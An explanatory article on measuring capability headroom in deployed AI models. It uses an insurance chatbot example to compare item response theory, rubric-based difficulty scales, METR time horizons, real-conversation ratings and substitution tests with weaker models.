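# Measuring how much of a deployed AI model's capability its tasks use

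## What capability headroom means and what has to be measured

Capability headroom is how far an AI model's capability exceeds what the tasks of a given deployment demand, and the excess is called surplus capability. A deployment is one use of a model, with its own tasks, users, tools and permissions, so the same model can have a lot of headroom in one deployment and none in another. Businesses need to measure headroom before they can tell whether a smaller model could do the same job for less money, and people who worry about accidents and misuse need the same measurement before they can tell whether surplus capability adds danger without benefit.

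A customer-service assistant makes a good test case. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, uses the example of Eva, a chatbot for a fictional car insurer. Eva greets customers, explains cover for electric cars, steers conversations back to the subject, and produces quotes. Its only tool is a function that takes a car's make, model, year and mileage plus the driver's age, and returns a monthly premium. The sample code runs Eva on Claude Opus 5.5, a large general-purpose model, though Anthropic suggests the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 for some set-ups where speed matters more.

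Eva probably uses a small share of Opus 5.5's capability, but that share cannot be given as a percentage, because a model has many abilities that do not add up to a whole, and nobody knows the limits of most of them. A usable answer has to compare what the model can do with what the work requires, one ability at a time, and set in advance how well the work must be done.

### Demand, capability and the quality floor

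Task demand is the level of each ability that a request needs for an acceptable result. A question about opening hours takes only a little reading, while a question about which of two policies covers a borrowed car takes some reasoning about their clauses. Demand also depends on how developers build the system around the model. In Anthropic's guide, the model's instructions include the insurer's products and opening hours, so the assistant, Eva, only has to find the right line and restate it, and needs no prior knowledge of the company.

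The other side of the comparison is the capability profile, a model's level on each of several abilities. A single overall score is not enough because models are uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1.99 standard deviations above the paper's human baseline on a competition mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles. The two scores average to about half a standard deviation above the baseline, which is far from either result. An operator who relied on that average to choose the model for a visual task would overestimate its ability.

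The quality floor is the standard the work has to meet. It defines what counts as an acceptable answer to one request and what share of requests must get one. Anthropic's guide sets several floors for the assistant Eva. It should interpret customers correctly and hand cases to a human correctly at least 95% of the time each, and get quotes right every time. It should also resolve 70–80% of inquiries with no human involved. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* advises customers to settle such choices on real workloads, using success criteria defined by their own team, because the company's strongest models now solve almost everything on many standard benchmarks.

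Given a floor, the sufficient model is the least capable model in a stated set that meets that floor. The set has to be stated because a comparison of two models can only show which of the two suffices, and a third, smaller model might also have met the floor.

### The formulas

Write c_k for the model's level on ability k, and d_k(x) for the level of that ability that request x demands. Headroom on that ability for that request is the difference:

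h_k(x) = c_k − d_k(x)

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* and call the result a margin. The margin is positive when the model comfortably exceeds the demand and negative when it falls short. The subtraction only makes sense if capability and demand are measured on the same scale, and building such scales is itself a research problem.

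A small example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) shows why the abilities have to be kept separate. A system has levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities, and a request demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Zhou and colleagues predict failure because the system is two levels short on the second ability, and its three spare levels on the third do not make up for that. In other tasks, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Prunty and colleagues allow for both cases with a formula that can be adjusted between averaging the margins (level minus demand) and taking the lowest one. On the two abilities that this request uses, the average margin is +0.5 and the lowest is −2, so the choice of rule can change the prediction from likely success to likely failure.

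*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) often models the chance of meeting a demand as σ(capability − demand), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts the margin into a probability. A margin of zero gives a 50% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes a margin of about 2.9 units. Part of the apparent surplus is therefore needed for reliability, and an operator who reduced capability to exactly the level of demand would get an assistant that fails half the time on its hardest requests. The sensible fix is to define c_k as the highest demand the model meets as often as the operator requires, and to count as surplus only the amount by which c_k exceeds the tasks' demand.

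For a whole deployment, the single demand gives way to a high quantile of demand:

H_k = c_k − Q_q(d_k)

Here Q_q(d_k) is the level that a share q of the requests do not exceed. If the floor is 95% of requests, q is 0.95. For Eva's quotes, the target is 100%, so q is 1 and Q_q(d_k) is the maximum. When a deployment uses several abilities, a model can clear the 95th percentile on each and still miss the 95% floor. If its reading falls short on 5% of requests and its arithmetic on a different 5%, it can fail one request in ten. The formula describes where the surplus lies, but whether the model meets the floor has to be checked on whole requests.

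### Average headroom and headroom at the peak

An invented example helps explain why to use a high quantile of demand rather than the average. An insurer tries three models on 1,000 customer requests. The small model solves 800, the medium one 900 and the large one 950. For simplicity, suppose that only one ability matters and that each model solves every request up to its own level and none above it. Of the requests, 800 demand level 2, 100 demand level 3, 50 demand level 4 and 50 demand level 5, which is beyond all three models. The average demand is 2.35.

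| Model | Level | Requests solved | Average headroom | Headroom at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 800 | −0.35 | −2 |
| Medium | 3 | 900 | 0.65 | −1 |
| Large | 4 | 950 | 1.65 | 0 |

The large model is unnecessary for 900 of the 1,000 requests because a cheaper model also solves them. Every model fails on another 50, and only the large model solves the remaining 50. But if the insurer's floor is 95%, only the large model is sufficient, and it has no headroom above that floor. The medium model has positive average headroom but still misses the floor.

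A deployed model can be far stronger than most of its requests need, while a weaker model would still be inadequate because a few requests need the stronger one. Much disagreement about surplus capability could arise because some people cite the capability that requests need on average and others cite the most that any request needs.

The result is also sensitive to the floor. If only the floor changes, from 95% to 90%, the medium model suffices and the large one has a full level of surplus. At 80%, the small model suffices and the surplus is two levels. Sampling error also makes the result uncertain. With 1,000 requests, a measured success rate of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the insurer could not be confident that even the large model meets its 95% floor.

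Two design choices can lower the peak without changing the floor. The insurer could send the hardest tenth of requests to its staff, leaving only requests that the medium model can solve. Or it could install a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer each request, and use the large model only for the few that need it. Both choices require recognising hard requests before they are answered, which is itself a task with its own demand. That is presumably why Anthropic's guide sets a separate target for escalation.

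The least realistic part of the example is how neatly the three models nest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as their overall scores rise. Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, sells a customer support agent that it says in *The age of vertical models is here* resolves almost two million issues a week. The company ran the agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and tested three later Claude models as replacements, but none did better on its support task, according to Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck*. Fin then trained its own small model for the job. By the company's figures in VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, it fully resolves 73.1% of issues, against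 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Fin sells that model, and the margin is only two points, but the case still shows a problem with the words "least capable" in the definition of a sufficient model. A specialised model can rank below a general one on nearly every ability but above it on the one the deployment needs, so which one is less capable depends on how they are ranked. Anyone who names a sufficient model should say whether they ranked the candidates by size, price, a general benchmark or profile.

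### Abilities that the tasks never exercise

The abilities discussed so far are ones the work uses at least a little, but a frontier model also has abilities that an insurance or billing assistant never uses. Virology is the usual concern. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In April 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio reports that the model scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who has taken the test. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, outscored all the experts on each of four biology knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

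If such a model handled only billing requests, even a million transcripts would contain no trace of this ability. In the terms above, d_k(x) is zero for every request, so success does not depend on c_k, and no pattern of successes and failures can carry information about it. In Prunty and colleagues' method, abilities that an item does not demand likewise contribute exactly zero to the calculation, and the estimate of an ability stays uncertain where evidence on it is sparse.

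Dropping the unused abilities is right for predicting success, but for measuring headroom it would remove the largest entries in the table. When the demand on an ability is zero, the formula gives h_k = c_k, so the whole ability is surplus.

Task results also only partly measure the abilities that the tasks do use. If every request in a deployment is easy, a strong model and a very strong one will both get nearly all of them right. Prunty and colleagues compare capability to a high jumper's best height. Watching an athlete repeatedly clear a one-metre bar shows that the athlete can jump one metre, but not how much higher they could go. Similarly, task results can show that a model is capable enough for its tasks, but finding out how much more capable it is requires harder tests from outside the deployment. Measuring headroom therefore requires measuring both the tasks and the model.

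### Why measured capability is usually too low

A test records what a model did under particular conditions, including how well its capabilities were elicited. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

One of these conditions is how much text the model may produce while working, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially in several areas, including cybersecurity and research-level mathematics, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets. AISI also expresses the effect in terms of task length. With 2.5 million tokens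 per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI argues that if the score is still rising with the token budget when the test stops, it is a lower bound on the model's capability.

Extra computation helps more on some tasks than others. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. This suggests that tight budgets have little effect on estimates of whether a model can handle short support conversations, but they do distort estimates of how far beyond those conversations the model could go.

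A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program around it that supplies its tools and instructions and decides when it may try again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do, and the evaluation organisation METR accordingly treats its own published figures as reasonable lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that omits the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Refusals can also hide ability. In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. An evaluator who marked refusals as wrong answers would have underestimated the model's ability.

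Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that any tester, however thorough, could find a model's capability ceiling. After a developer has finished training a model, other people can still get more out of it with extra computation, better scaffolds, or assets the developer never had, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues regard the absolute ceiling as an increasingly elusive target, and prefer to ask what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. That question is also better for measuring headroom, because it can be answered. It also shows that a deployment has two relevant values of c_k: what a determined person could get from the model under good conditions, and what anyone could get from it through Eva's chat window, where the sample code limits each reply to 2,048 tokens. Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish the model layer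 from the system layer, which includes interfaces and tools.

Weak elicitation makes headroom look smaller than it is, whether testers underrate the large model or the small one. Underrating the large model hides some of its surplus. An underrated small model appears to miss a floor that it would meet with better prompting, so the large model looks necessary when it isn't. Contamination is a common error in the other direction. When test questions resemble material from a model's training data, the model can score well from memory, which Zhou and colleagues list as a cause of overestimated ability. A test score therefore isn't always a lower bound on ability, even though weak elicitation can only lower it.

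### Autonomy, permissions and cost

Three other kinds of excess often travel with surplus capability, and each can exist without it.

Autonomy is how much a model does without a person checking. A model may be able to work alone for hours while its users approve every step. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. An operator can close that gap by loosening supervision, without changing the model or the difficulty of the requests.

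Permissions determine which tools and data a system lets the model use. Eva can call the quote function, and the sample code raises an error if the model tries to use any other tool. Giving the same model write access to every customer's account would not change its capability, but it would greatly increase the harm the model could do by mistake. Under the security principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its job needs. Whether that principle should also apply to capability is a separate question. A weak model with excess permissions is a different problem from a strong model with hardly any, and a measure of headroom detects only the second.

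Cost is the easiest to confuse with capability, since stronger models usually cost more. But an operator can change what it spends while keeping the same model. Anthropic's *Choosing the right model* describes an effort setting that trades intelligence for speed and lower cost within a single model. Prices can also change while a task, such as answering a customer's question about a premium, stays equally difficult. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months.

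Raffel also retells a story in which the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built a whole framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the fault by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. That may be true, but the story is direct evidence only that Fable did more work than the fix needed. To show surplus capability, someone would have to give the weaker model the same fault and see whether it can fix it.

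Researchers have tried that and several other approaches. Some rate tasks and models on the same scales, so that a task's difficulty can be subtracted from a model's ability. Others skip the ratings and give the same work to weaker models, or study routers that divide requests between cheap and expensive models. Others keep the same model but take away some of its ability to see when its work gets worse. Records of real use show the mix of requests that people actually send, which none of the other approaches can provide.

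## Rating tasks by how much capability they demand

Researchers have built common scales for tasks and models in four main ways. Psychologists estimate difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics, METR timed skilled people, and Anthropic had a model rate transcripts of real conversations. These methods measure different things, so an operator who applied all of them to Eva, the insurance assistant, could get a different headroom from each one.

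### Difficulty estimated from many models' answers

Item response theory comes from the testing of people, where it scores the test-takers and the questions together. In its two-parameter logistic form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and as before, a margin of zero gives a 50% chance.

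For a model with ability 2 and a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, the exponent is −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5. Since e^−1.5 is about 0.22, the model's chance of answering correctly is 1/1.22, or about 82%. If the discrimination were 0.5, the chance would be about 62%.

Difficulty is not directly observable, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the recorded answers most likely. Suppose five models have abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the question's discrimination is 1, and two of the models answer correctly. The difficulty fits best when the five predicted chances of a correct answer add up to 2. They add up to 2.08 at a difficulty of 0.5 and 1.99 at 0.6, so the estimate is about 0.59. If only one model had answered correctly, the estimate would be about 1.9. In a real fit the abilities are unknown too, so the program adjusts all the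 values together.

If all five models answer a request correctly, the calculation gives no finite estimate of its difficulty. The predicted chances of success always add up to less than 5, so the estimate falls without limit. This is a problem for a support assistant because most of its requests are easy. An operator who tests only strong models will learn that the requests are below the level of all of them, but not how far below, so the pool has to include models weak enough to fail.

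Given such a pool, a deployment's profile is the distribution of difficulty b across its requests. A model needs an ability θ of at least b + 2.94/a for a 95% chance of success on a request with discrimination a, and any ability above that is headroom. If Eva's 95th-percentile request has difficulty 0.6 and discrimination 1.5, the model needs an ability of about 2.6, so a model with an ability of 4 has about 1.4 units of headroom.

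Live requests are new, however, and no pool of models has answered them. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, get around this by predicting a request's difficulty from its text. Their program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses learned weights to convert the list into a difficulty and a set of discriminations, one for each of several abilities. They trained and tested it with 20 models and 12 datasets. The router then picks the model with the best value of

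α × (predicted success) − β × (cost)

where α and β add up to 1. On their cost scale GPT-4o is 1 and DeepSeek-Chat is 0.028. If α is 0.8 and the predicted chances of success are 95% and 90%, GPT-4o scores 0.56 and DeepSeek-Chat 0.71, so the request goes to the cheaper model. Song and colleagues report that their router beats most of the alternatives they tried.

The simpler version adds up the abilities, each weighted by its discrimination, and then subtracts the difficulty, so a large surplus in one ability can cancel a shortage in another. A second version compares ability with difficulty one dimension at a time, which is closer to a headroom calculation. Both versions assume that a more able model is always more likely to succeed, but when AISI compared new models with their predecessors, it found that this was false for a minority of tasks.

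A more basic objection is that the scale depends on which models are in the pool. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the rubrics that Zhou and colleagues published, argued in a 2026 essay that this makes such methods unstable for AI, because the population of models changes every few months. The group cites earlier analyses that variously found three, two, or one underlying abilities in language models. An ability that most models in a pool share does not explain differences between them, so the analysis misses it. This is a serious flaw in a measure of surplus, because it would leave out the abilities that every candidate has in abundance.

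### Difficulty read from a rubric

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the abilities in advance. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it, which make it harder in other ways. Length has its own scale because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but requires no better arithmetic.

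Each scale runs from 0 to "5 and above", with a description and three sample questions for each level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate percentage measures how hard the answer is to guess, and a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and 15 models answered the questions. To find a model's level on one scale, Zhou and colleagues sort the questions by their rating on that scale and leave out any with a higher rating on another. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each rating, and the model's level is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B's level is 4.3. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly,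 and Zhou and colleagues calculate that this score would fall below 40% if the test repeated its hardest questions 500 times, while the level would stay at 4.3. The level also depends only on the model's own answers, so adding new models cannot change it.

For Eva, an operator would have a model rate a sample of customers' messages and take the 95th percentile on each scale. Here is what part of the result might look like, with invented numbers and a model whose 50% level is 5 throughout:

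| Scale | Demand at the 95th percentile | Steepness of the model's curve | Level with 95% success | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Applied knowledge, including law and business | 3 | 1 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The steepness of a curve corresponds to discrimination, and it affects whether the model has surplus capability. Although the 50% level and the demand are the same for both, the model has some surplus on attention but falls short on applied knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found similar differences in real curves, which were steep for attention and much flatter for knowledge of social sciences.

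The shortfall in the table may also be an artefact, because Eva's instructions supply the product details. Raters should see those instructions as well as the messages.

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by training a classifier to predict from them whether a given model would answer a question correctly. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the classifier scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the question text matched the classifier on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. The classifier took four seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned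 language model.

The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of that version, reports that the method's predictions on new tasks are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure may be an AUROC, since the AUROCs for those two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87. If it is the share of correct predictions, it should be compared with the roughly 71% accuracy of always predicting that GPT-4o will succeed on these benchmarks.

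Either way, the ratings contain real information about difficulty, but they may not put each request at the right level. Five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.86 on average against that consensus, where 1 is the maximum. Zhou and colleagues call this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. The distinction matters for headroom because a rank correlation stays perfect even if the rater puts every question one level too high, and a one-level error would eliminate the surplus on attention in the table. Good predictions would not reveal the error either, since a classifier can learn to correct for it.

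The benchmark also has few questions rated 5, and the best models in the study still answered a fair share of them correctly, so any level above 5 is an extrapolation. Those models included OpenAI's o1, which is now far behind the frontier. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it built the first version. An operator could still use the scales to rate Eva's requests, which are mostly easy, but not to measure how far a 2026 model's capability exceeds what those requests demand.

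Rating the requests could take little work, because Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set. *Scales++* (2025) also uses GPT-4o's ratings on these scales, but to pick small sets of test questions that can stand in for large benchmarks.

### Difficulty measured in human time

METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which gives difficulty a unit that anyone can understand. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve:

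P = σ(β(log h − log t))

This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time t in place of difficulty and the same slope β for every task. The model's ability is the logarithm of h, its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

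*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original results, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months. In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had already warned that estimates above 16 hours from its older tasks were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from those older tasks, in which METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

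Since the tasks are mostly software work, a coding assistant is a fairer example here than Eva. Its operator would estimate how long a person would take to do each job in a sample. If 95% of the jobs take under four hours, a model's 12-hour horizon is three times that limit, or about 1.6 doublings longer. At one doubling every four months, that is about six months of progress.

That figure is for 50% reliability, though, which is too low for most operators. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but not for 99%, because measuring those would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The scale is therefore least informative at the reliability levels operators usually want.

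A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's professionals start each task with little background, so its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire could do in two hours. An operator that used its own experienced developers' times would rate its jobs as easier than they are on METR's scale, and so overstate the headroom.

A doubling of human time also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many support requests probably take between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where several doublings of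 apparent headroom may represent very little extra capability.

Errors in the human times affect estimates of headroom more than they affect METR's best-known use of the data, tracking progress, because headroom depends on the time horizon itself rather than on how fast it grows. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could correspond to a true one anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

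Even perfectly accurate task times would leave out much of what makes a task hard for a model. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of the outcomes. The horizon therefore can't show whether a deployment that repeats one kind of two-hour job has plenty of headroom or none.

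The kind of work is one such factor. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other areas but differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. An operator who used a model's software horizon to estimate its headroom for research planning would probably conclude that the model is far more capable than the work requires, when in fact it is not capable enough.

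Any single scale can mislead in this way. Morris and colleagues propose a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks after adjusting each for human performance. In their two-test example, the index falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while the average score rises by 0.89. The score for visual puzzles rose by 1.49 and the score for mathematics by 0.30, so a deployment that only did mathematics would have gained about a third of the headroom that the average suggests.

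### Ratings of real conversations

All of these scales rest on tasks written as tests, whereas Anthropic (2026) rated what people actually send to its models. For the January edition of its *Economic Index*, the company sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer app, and a million transcripts from its API, which is mostly used by businesses. The sample dates from November 2025, when most of the traffic went to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic asked Claude the same questions about each conversation and turned the answers into five measures it calls "economic primitives": complexity, skill level, purpose, autonomy and success.

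The time a person would need without AI and the years of schooling needed to understand the prompt are two ratings that could measure how much capability a task demands. Schooling is a weak predictor of whether Claude will succeed. Claude completed 70% of tasks that require less than a high school education and 66% of those that require a college degree. Work may be hard for educated people and for language models for different reasons, or people may only bring Claude the degree-level work they expect it to manage.

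Claude's success rate falls more clearly with the time a task would take a person. On the API, it was about 60% for tasks under an hour and about 45% for tasks over five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The rate fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. In METR's tests, the same model reached 50% at about 2 hours.

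Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap. People can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and they choose tasks they are fairly confident will work. Because users help, the 19-hour figure reflects Claude and its user working together, and counting all of it as the model's capability would overstate the headroom of an assistant that works alone. Because users choose tasks they expect to work, the records include few of the tasks that would show the model's limits.

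Eva's operator could ask the same questions about its own transcripts. The profile might show that a typical request would take a clerk four minutes, that 95% would take under 25 minutes, and how often Eva succeeds at each length. Headroom would then be the gap between 25 minutes and the length at which Eva's success rate drops below the floor. The operator would have to fit the curve of success against task length to Eva's own records, because Anthropic's curve covers every kind of API work. Anthropic's 60% success rate on tasks under an hour is so far below a 95% floor that even the simplest request would appear to have negative headroom.

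The weakest part of the method is that Claude judges whether Claude succeeded. A model that misreads an insurance clause may well misread it again when it grades the answer, and a larger sample does not remove that error. Anthropic says it tested the accuracy of its measures, but a support desk has better evidence because it can see whether the customer came back with the same problem or staff had to reverse the answer.

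### Moving from benchmarks to live requests

A scale that works on benchmark questions may not work on a company's own requests. AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks, which gives some idea of the loss. Real requests are often vague, refer to earlier conversations, or have no single right answer, so they could differ from benchmarks more than benchmarks differ from each other.

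Tests on real work suggest that benchmark-based scales can overrate models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score.

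*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from that index with those OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap could come from Naam's method, which converts index scores into horizons instead of using METR's measurements. But even a fraction of the gap would turn the coding assistant's 1.6 doublings of headroom into a deficit.

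In Anthropic's records, by contrast, horizons are longer in real use than in METR's tests. The two findings are compatible because a model does better than a benchmark predicts when people choose which tasks to give it and help it along, and worse when an organisation gives it whatever work comes up. Eva is closer to the second case, since customers don't pick questions to suit the model. Its operator therefore can't apply a single correction factor to benchmark-based headroom, and has to check the ratings against its own results.

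To check the ratings, the operator takes 300 requests for which they predict a 95% chance of success and has people mark the answers. About 15 should be wrong, give or take 4, so 30 wrong answers would be strong evidence that the ratings overstate the model's chance of success on this kind of work. If the number is close to 15, the ratings are reliable for the model the operator already uses. The operator still would not know whether a smaller model could handle the requests with the lowest ratings, and the direct way to find out is to try them on one.

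## Tests that give the same tasks to weaker models

A substitution test replaces the model with a weaker one, keeps the requests, tools and scoring the same, and counts the requests that fail as a result. It doesn't need a scale of difficulty, because if the weaker model succeeds on a request, the request required no more capability than that model has.

Suppose the operator of Eva, the insurance assistant, reruns 300 customer requests on a smaller model. Each request falls into one of four groups:

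| | Small model succeeds | Small model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large model succeeds | 255 | 27 |
| Large model fails | 6 | 12 |

Coverage, the share of requests that a model handles acceptably, is 94% for the large model (282 of 300) and 87% for the small one (261 of 300). The seven-point difference understates how many customers do worse with the small model, because 27 lose an acceptable answer while 6 others gain one. The small model would meet a minimum coverage of 85% but not 90%.

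The large model's extra capability made no difference to the outcome on 255 of the requests. An even smaller model might have handled many of them. To find the sufficient model, the operator has to test progressively smaller models until coverage drops below the floor.

### A million queries on local models

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested how much of the work that now goes to data centres could run on people's own computers. They gave more than a million queries to over 20 "local" models, from families such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For comparison, they tested three frontier models of October 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

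About half of the queries come from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts. Most of the rest come from NaturalReasoning, a set of reasoning questions mainly about science, mathematics and computing. The others come from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

| Queries | Number | Best single local model (GPT-OSS-120B) | At least one local model |
|---|---|---|---|
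| WildChat | 500,000 | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,500 | 51.5% | 77.0% |
| Reported overall | | 71.4% | 88.7% |

The best local model, GPT-OSS-120B, is large by ordinary standards. It has 120 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters per token. GPT-OSS-120B can run on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. Coverage was lower for the smaller models Qwen3-14B (60.0%) and Qwen3-4B (49.6%).

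The 71.4% is the plain average of the four scores above it, so 12,000 exam questions count as much as half a million chats. Like the other overall figures, it is not a share of the million queries. Weighting by the number of queries would raise it to about 76%. An operator with a purely conversational deployment would do better to start from the 88.9% on chat than from either number.

### One model or any of twenty

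The 88.7% figure counts a query as covered if any of the local models answers it acceptably. To reach that figure, an operator would have to run all the models and use an oracle router, a hypothetical router that chooses a model for each query based on which ones turned out to answer it acceptably. An operator who replaces a frontier model with one local model can expect coverage closer to 71%.

Part of the 17-point gap is real, because models have different strengths. The rest comes from the number of attempts. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers to each question, so a model that guesses is right 10% of the time. If 20 models guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Twenty models with no knowledge would come close to the 92.4% in the table. Real models know a lot and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck contributes much less, but the 92.4% isn't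 corrected for it. WildChat has a similar problem, because a judge that sometimes errs gets more than 20 chances to call a local answer good enough.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect and use it to explain why their local models together beat the frontier models on all three reasoning and knowledge tests. The frontier score on each test equals that of the best single frontier model, so the comparison seems to be between the combined successes of 20 models and those of one model at a time.

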